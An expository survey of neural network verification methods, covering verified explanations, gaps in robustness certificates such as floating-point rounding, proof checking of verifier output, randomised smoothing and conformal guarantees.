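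A complete verifier gives a counterfactual for each kept feature, because a feature is kept only when the verifier finds a witness with a different class. The witness for a is (0, 0, 0), which also changes b and c, so it doesn't show that changing a alone could reverse the decision. In fact, changing only a gives (0, 1, 1), which still scores 0.3.

The witness does support a narrower claim, that a determines the decision when b and c are both 0. Restoring a to 1 and changing nothing else gives (1, 0, 0), which scores 0.8, so the applicant is accepted again. This had to happen, since the verifier had already proved that b and c can't change the decision while a stays at 1. An ordinary counterfactual that changes several features doesn't include a comparison that isolates one of them.

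### What happens if a search replaces the verifier

If a verifier runs out of time, the program keeps the feature, so the explanation may be larger than necessary but is still sufficient. If the program instead uses a search and drops a feature whenever the search finds nothing, a missed counterexample can make the explanation too small, and the claim that it is sufficient may be false.

Suppose a program frees the features of the scoring rule in the order a, c, b and tests ten random points each time. It correctly drops a. With a and c free and b fixed at 1, the score is zero or less only if 2a + 0.5c is at most 0.2, which is true of 2% of the possible points. There is about an 82% chance that all ten samples miss these points, in which case the program also drops c. With all three features free, 23% of the points lead to a refusal, so the program will probably find one and keep b. It then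 reports {b} as sufficient, even though the applicant (0, 1, 0) has the same b and is refused.

A gradient search would avoid this mistake because the score is linear, but it can make the same mistake on a network whose gradient is flat or leads to a local minimum.

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampling leads to false explanations. Their networks take tabular data and add up the outputs of one small function per feature. In one version of their method, they replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then checked the results with α,β-CROWN.

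| Dataset | Method | Average number of features | Time | Share proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Verifier | 3.8 | 133 s | 100% |
| | Sampling | 2.7 | 5 s | 31% |
| FICO HELOC | Verifier | 5.6 | 318 s | 100% |
| | Sampling | 3.0 | 7 s | 25% |

The verifier-based method finds the smallest sufficient set for each input, so any smaller set that sampling gives must be wrong. Sampling still does better on the two measures that papers in this field usually report, because it was much faster and its explanations were smaller.

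Established explanation tools have the same problem. Anchors and SIS both use sampling to look for a nearly sufficient set of features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked both tools' explanations for 100 images from each of three datasets. Of the Anchors explanations, 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on traffic signs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. SIS was also slower than the verified method on MNIST, taking 323 seconds per image compared with 122.

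Anchors explanations are meant to hold only with high probability under the method's own way of sampling. These results don't contradict that, but they show that the explanations are no substitute for a guarantee. In one example, Wu and colleagues kept the part of a "keep right" sign that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest of the image, and the network labelled the result "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

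### Explanations for images

VeriX, built by Wu and colleagues, uses the verifier Marabou. It changes one pixel at a time, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and then frees the least influential pixels first, which usually leaves a smaller explanation. On MNIST, with changes of up to 5% in each free pixel, the average explanation had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. A random order gave 294 pixels. On traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, the average was 357 pixels and 854 seconds.

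The explanations sometimes contain pixels that a person would ignore. For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept part of the black background as well as the white strokes. White pixels in those places could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3, so the network's decision depends on those places being black. An explanation made only of the strokes would look more natural but would not be sufficient.

The size of an explanation also depends on how much the values of the free pixels may change. For one picture of a 0, the network was robust to changes of 1%, so the explanation was empty. With larger changes, more pixels had to stay fixed. Readers need to know the allowed range to tell what an explanation guarantees.

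Loose bounds add further pixels to an explanation. When Wu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier on MNIST, the average time fell to 106 seconds, but the explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The larger explanations were still sufficient, but many of their pixels were included only because the verifier could not prove that they could be left out.

### Fewer queries and smaller networks

A picture with 784 pixels can require 784 queries, and each query can be very slow. Later methods reduce the number of queries, the time each one takes, or both.

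*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations than VeriX in less time. VeriX+ tries to free many features at once and splits the group in half if the proof fails. It also chooses the order in which to try features using bounds from a verifier instead of trial changes to single pixels.

Bassan and colleagues (2025) build a much smaller network by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each score, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the full network's score, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the full one.

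Their example is a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. At the input (0, 1, 1), class 2 wins with a score of 46 to 15. The table shows how the scores change as features become free.

| Features held fixed | Network | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Full | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | Three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Sufficient |
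| 3 | Three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| 3 | Two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Sufficient |

When the ranges overlap, the program runs the full network on a counterexample from the small network. If the full network's class changes, the program keeps the feature. If not, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, as in the last row.

Merging cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from about six and a half hours to under three on traffic signs. It does not change the final explanation, but it produces a smaller one when time is limited. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

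### Finding the smallest explanation

The methods for general networks guarantee only that no single feature can be removed from the explanation. The set {b, c} meets that condition even though {a} is smaller. The number of queries needed to find the smallest sufficient set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

For neural additive models, Bassan and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that the task is much easier. Such a model has the form

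score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network with a single input. The features don't interact, so a verifier can work out separately how far each one could lower the score. The scoring rule is a simple example. Freeing a, b or c can lower the score by 2, 1 or 0.5, and the applicant's score is 2.3. The best strategy is to free the features with the smallest effects first. Freeing c and b costs 1.5, which is safe, but freeing a as well brings the total to 3.5. The smallest explanation is therefore {a}.

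The verifier has to bound each effect only closely enough to rank the features. The program then finds the cut-off by binary search. The next table compares this with the one-at-a-time method, which tests the least sensitive features first.

| Dataset | Smallest set: features, time | One at a time: features, time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8, 133 s | 3.8, 407 s |
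| FICO HELOC | 5.6, 318 s | 9.5, 250 s |

The method is not always faster, as the FICO HELOC results show. On the credit data, a good order alone came within a tenth of a feature of the smallest possible average. The method's main limitation is that it requires an additive model, so it can't explain a network already trained in another form.

### Pixels the verifier cannot decide about

On larger networks, most of an explanation can come from timeouts. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed standard explanations for networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was included because of a timeout, without evidence that it mattered.

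Their alternative sorts features into three groups:

- Invariant: the verifier proves that freeing the feature cannot change the class.
- Counterfactual: the verifier finds an input with a different class.
- Unknown: the verifier runs out of time.

The invariant features stay free, as before, and the unknown features also stay free during later queries, even though they remain part of the explanation. This enlarges the region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In an example with nine features from a breast cancer dataset, the standard method keeps features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 has a counterexample. The new method marks feature 7 as unknown and leaves it free. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9 as well.

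| Network and images | Standard: pixels, with a counterfactual, time | Unknown pixels left free: pixels, with a counterfactual, time |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 248, 0, 45 min | 255, 160, 10 min |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 461, 0, 150 min | 462, 210, 19 min |
| Larger, MNIST | 452, 0, 239 min | 457, 207, 74 min |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 731, 0, 425 min | 733, 467, 109 min |

The explanations are slightly larger but take far less time and contain more information. The figures for the larger network are averages over only three images.

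The counterfactuals are weaker evidence than those from a complete verifier. De Palma and colleagues describe the features that have a counterfactual as clearly decisive. But the unknown features vary in the same query, and nobody has proved that they can't change the class by themselves. Restoring feature 9 to its original value might therefore leave the class changed. For each counterfactual, running the network once more with the tested feature restored would show whether this happens.

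The paper also shows that a better search can make proof-based explanations much faster to compute. For traffic signs and a small network of 100 ReLUs, the average time fell from 477 seconds with VeriX+'s halving strategy to 30 seconds with all the improvements. The largest reduction, from 275 to 55 seconds, came from a new search for counterexamples that starts where the previous search ended and changes only the newly freed feature. When it finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't have to attempt a proof that cannot succeed.

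### "Even if" explanations

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observe that some mistakes are more dangerous than others. Reading a stop sign as "60 kph", for example, is worse than reading it as "no passing". Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class and ranks the features by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the most influential feature, for which a verifier can prove that the dangerous class will not overtake the correct one even if all the listed features change by up to ε.

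ViTaX lets the listed features vary and keeps the others fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient explanation like VeriX's. ViTaX listed an average of 121 features on MNIST in 12 seconds and 31 on traffic signs in 47 seconds. On the same networks, VeriX kept 472 features in 700 seconds and 765 in 1,536 seconds. In the paper's results table, fewer features count as better for both tools. However, a small set from VeriX means that a few features are enough to secure the decision, while a small set from ViTaX means that the proof fails after only a few features are free, so the network may be fragile. Wang and colleagues argue that a short list is still useful because it shows where the weakness is concentrated.

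The proof also compares the correct class only with the named one, so it doesn't fully establish that "the classification persists". Under these changes, the network might still classify a stop sign as "no passing", even if the proof rules out "60 kph".

### Are proved explanations too large to help?

De Palma and colleagues call one explanation that the standard method produced for an MNIST digit "too large to be meaningful". On their larger network, the method kept an average of 452 of 784 pixels, or 58%. A reader learns little about a decision from knowing that more than half of the image was enough for it.

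The size of an explanation depends partly on the method used to find it. For traffic signs and the network with 100 ReLUs, explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's pixel order and 287 with the order De Palma and colleagues recommend, and both sets were equally well proved. The objection is much weaker for tabular data, where the smallest explanations had about four to six features, because a person can easily read a list that short and knows what each feature means.

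However, a smaller explanation is not necessarily more helpful. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* leaves the question of whether its explanations are useful to people for future work. In the studies of counterfactuals described earlier, explanations that seemed helpful did not always improve people's predictions of what a model would do. For images, I think the objection is largely right at present. A map of several hundred pixels, many of them marked "unknown", is hard to interpret, even if it occasionally reveals something unexpected, such as the role of the background in the handwritten 2.

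A proof can still answer a narrow question when the full explanation is too large to read. Wu and colleagues give the example of a dermatology model whose explanation mentions only a patient's skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. A doctor who suspects this can check it without finding the smallest sufficient set of features. The doctor fixes the lesions, lets skin tone and any other features that might vary with it change, and searches for an input that changes the diagnosis. Finding one would confirm the suspicion for this patient, and proving that none exists would rule it out within the allowed range.

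## What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certified network can still fail in use. The certified property may be too narrow, the deployed network may compute slightly different numbers from the one the verifier analysed, or the verifier may have a bug.

### One region and one property

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network reads one picture of a 7 correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.1. The proof does not cover other pictures or larger changes to this one. It also does not cover the same 7 moved one pixel to the right. A person would hardly notice the move, but some black pixels along the edge of the stroke turn white, which changes their values by up to 1.

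A small perturbation can also change the correct label. On a chest scan, for example, a tumour might appear as a patch 8% brighter than its surroundings. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation region around a healthy scan includes the same scan with the tumour. Proving that the network labels every scan in this region "healthy" therefore proves that it misses the tumour.

A robustness certificate also doesn't show that the network's label is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) counts an input as robust if the network gives nearby inputs the same label, whether or not that label is right. On CIFAR-10, the basic version of the method certified 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly labelled. On HIGGS, a two-class particle-physics dataset, the figures were 82.9% and 62.7%, so nearly a quarter of the certificates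 guarantee that a wrong label stays the same for nearby inputs.

A better specification can deal with some of these problems. To cover the shifted 7, one can describe the image with a single number t between 0 and 1:

image = (1 − t) · original + t · shifted copy.

This formula is linear in t, so a verifier can treat it as an extra first layer and prove the property for every t, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. A system can run the check on each new input as it arrives. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, although those experiments used networks trained to be easy to certify.

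Requiring robustness around every possible input would be too strict, because any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and small changes to inputs near that boundary can change their label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a weaker condition, confidence-based robustness, which allows changes of label only near the boundary. The paper also explains that specifications usually cover only small regions around known examples because, in most cases, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the ideal set, which is exactly the inputs the network will receive in use.

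The property can be too weak even when the region is large. One property of the collision-avoidance networks is that they do not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this rules out one bad piece of advice, but whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on which turn the network recommends and how both aircraft move afterwards. CORA, one of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, can also analyse a network together with the system it controls. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over a period of time.

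Someone also has to translate between the real problem and the network's numbers. If a form has a yes-or-no question coded as 0 or 1, the specification often allows the whole range from 0 to 1, because listing separate values makes verification much slower. A proof over the range is valid for both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any possible form. Vehicle, a specification language, lets users write this translation as part of the specification. It can also pass a proved network property to Agda, a proof assistant, for use in a proof about the larger program.

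### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds, so its results can depend on the order of addition, as with the competition counterexamples that failed on another computer. Szász and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³. Adding the three numbers in the order listed therefore gives 0, while adding 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first gives the correct sum, 1.

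A careful verifier allows for its own rounding by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. This still doesn't guarantee that its interval contains the deployed result:

| Order of addition | Deployed result | Interval the verifier computes in this order |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The true sum is 1, and both intervals contain it. But suppose the property requires a result of at least 0.5. A verifier that adds in the second order would prove the property, and a deployed network that adds in the first order would violate it. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would also give 1.

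The paper's main proposition generalises this example. For every environment that uses standard floating-point numbers and may add a list of numbers in any order, there are inputs and an order of addition for which the verifier's interval misses a result the environment can produce. The same holds for linear bounds and zonotopes, because they work much like intervals on a plain sum of constants.

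To show this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of addition. They tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which is part of the current competition winner. Each verifier failed to detect hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. In one of these two cases, the bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they argue that a verifier should still cover it because it is hard to list every order of addition a complex system might use.

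A verifier can be sound for a deployed network if the order of addition is fixed and known, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is hard to guarantee because parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, and the standard ONNX file format doesn't specify the order.

#### How often does rounding break a certificate?

Murray's results suggest that the answer depends on who chose the weights. The experiments used a certifier whose code had itself been formally verified and which computes in exact arithmetic, so neither bugs nor its own rounding were likely to explain any false certificates. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only at tiny distances, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use, it found none among the certified test images. (This is again a search that found nothing,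 so it is not a proof.)

The results were different when an adversary could choose the weights. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore a much bigger concern for a network from an untrusted source than for one a company trained itself.

#### Certificates that allow for rounding

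Murray's method starts from a simple check. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. An input x is robust within distance ε if, for every rival class,

margin(x) > L · ε.

For network A from the earlier sections, the steepest slope is 10, so L is 10. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.5, and the check certifies every ε below 0.05. The nearest counterexample is 0.65 away, at x = 0.95. The check is very fast, but the range it certifies can be much smaller than the range that is actually safe.

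It also doesn't apply directly to a deployed network. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so the deployed margin has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps L for the real-valued network and subtracts two limits on the rounding error:

computed margin(x) − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Subtracting E₁, the largest possible rounding error at x, from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Then subtracting L · ε gives a lower bound on the exact margin anywhere in the region. Also subtracting E₂, the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the region, gives a lower bound on the margin the deployed network would compute there.

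The table shows the share of test inputs certified with and without these terms, for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray tightened the error limits by comparing each run with a more precise 64-bit run.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
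| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The error limits grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the small changes the certificate has to cover. The size of the network doesn't explain the larger loss, because a network of the same design lost only 1.2 points on handwritten characters.

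The limits on rounding error hold for any order of addition, which answers the main objection from Szász and colleagues for this kind of network. The proof checker Rocq has verified the theory for only one fixed order, and the Python program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof. The method covers straight-line distance and fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU, but it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

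Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem because it stores numbers as scaled integers, and integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number grows too large for its storage. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to sound verification of deployed networks, because the rounding error from converting a network to this form has a known limit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* adds that networks usually keep most of their accuracy with 8-bit integers. But ordinary verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN work with real numbers, so fixed-point networks need different methods, such as integer programming.

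### Checking the verifier's own work

Verifiers are large programs, and their wrong answers on SoundnessBench and in the competitions show that they contain bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it close to infeasible to prove that a mature verifier is correct. It is more practical for the verifier to record the steps that led to each answer, so that a much smaller program can check it.

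The version of Marabou described earlier does this for unsatisfiable answers, recording its tree of case splits and a list of multipliers at each end of the tree. The checker then does the following:

1. It compares the query at the top of the tree with the original query.
2. At every split, it confirms that the branches cover both the active and the inactive case.
3. It confirms every limit that Marabou deduced from a ReLU.
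4. At every end of the tree, it multiplies the equations by the recorded numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible.

The last step relies on Farkas' lemma, as in the earlier example that ended with the impossible equation −2x₁ + 2x₂ − t₂ = 0. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers.

Isac and colleagues switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds when they measured the 5.7% average overhead reported earlier, because the proof system didn't support those methods yet. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes made during simplification.

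The checker accepted the complete proof for 97 of the 113 unsatisfiable answers. In each of the other 16, it rejected at least one leaf of the proof tree, for a total of 77 rejected leaves out of more than 1.46 million. Isac and colleagues gave these 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that is usually much too slow for whole networks. It took less than 20 seconds per case to confirm that none had a solution. Marabou had therefore answered correctly but recorded some faulty reasons, probably because of rounding.

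That first checker was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it could also be wrong. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if the multipliers pass its central check, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved several facts about how it handles case splits, but they have not yet proved the whole checker correct. The exact arithmetic makes it slower than the C++ version.

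Most verifiers offer less than this. In its comparison of existing tools, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists proof certificates for Marabou but not for α,β-CROWN. Marabou was not among the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for stating and proving facts about networks in the proof assistant Lean. The system can use stronger tools without trusting them, because a small checker in Lean confirms the bounds that an outside verifier exports. Rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN inside Lean, including its splitting, is still in progress.

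A checked proof still concerns the network computed in exact real arithmetic. In Murray's experiments, a certifier with verified code produced false certificates, so correct code does not prevent rounding problems.

### Randomised smoothing

Some methods give a statistical guarantee without analysing the network's formulas. Randomised smoothing replaces any classifier f with a more stable one, g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is independent for each input value and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

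In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how stable g is. If f gives label c to noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is more than ½, then g gives label c to every input within a straight-line distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.977 it is about 2, so the guaranteed distance is 2σ.

Moving the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape, so the clouds around two nearby inputs largely overlap. In the worst case, the inputs that f labels c all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the input moves straight towards that boundary. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise away from x, and the probability of c falls to ½ when the input reaches it.

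For a real network, nobody knows p exactly, so a program chooses c from a small sample of noisy copies, then estimates p from a larger one. If all of 100,000 new noisy copies receive label c, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is about 3.8σ. The 99.9% confidence means that, for any given input, the sampling procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate.

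Even a large sample with no counterexamples can't prove that f is robust, because it can miss a rare one. Sampling works for g because g depends only on how common each label is among noisy copies of the input. Suppose f has one input and gives the wrong label only between 0.500 and 0.501. At x = 0.49, f is not robust even to a change of 0.02. With σ = 0.1, fewer than 0.5% of the noisy copies land in the bad interval, so g gives the right label at x = 0.49 and everywhere within about 0.26 of it, but the same certificate would be false for f.

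A certificate from randomised smoothing is useful only if people deploy the smoothed classifier g. Each answer from g takes many runs of the network and is an estimate, so g may decline to answer and has a small chance of returning the wrong label. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but makes images harder to classify.

The main advantage is that f can be any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of the ImageNet test images they tried, within a distance of 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, shifts each by about a third of one brightness level, although an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

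### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and gives a probabilistic guarantee about the next random input, not about every input. Suppose a program draws 999 inputs at random from a perturbation region and sorts their margins from lowest to highest. If the next input comes from the same source, its margin is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it falls below the tenth lowest of the first 999 is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If that tenth margin is positive, the network will keep its label on the new input with a probability of at least 99%.

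This argument requires no information about the network or assumptions about the shape of the distribution. However, the new input must come from the same source as the sample, so the argument gives no protection against an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately. The 1% is also an average over possible samples, and with an unlucky sample, new inputs can fall below the threshold more than 1% of the time.

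Ladner and colleagues list conformal methods in both NNV and its Python successor, n2v. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that such tools also lack proofs that an independent program could check. It suggests developing them in Rocq, because Rocq already has strong libraries for probability theory.

A conformal result is still more informative than a failed search. A gradient search that finds no counterexample gives no probability that the next input will be safe, because it chose its inputs by following gradients.

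But a conformal guarantee can hold for a network that is not robust, such as the ten-input version of A. The next random input would probably keep its label, as guaranteed, but an attacker could still change the label by setting all ten inputs to 1.
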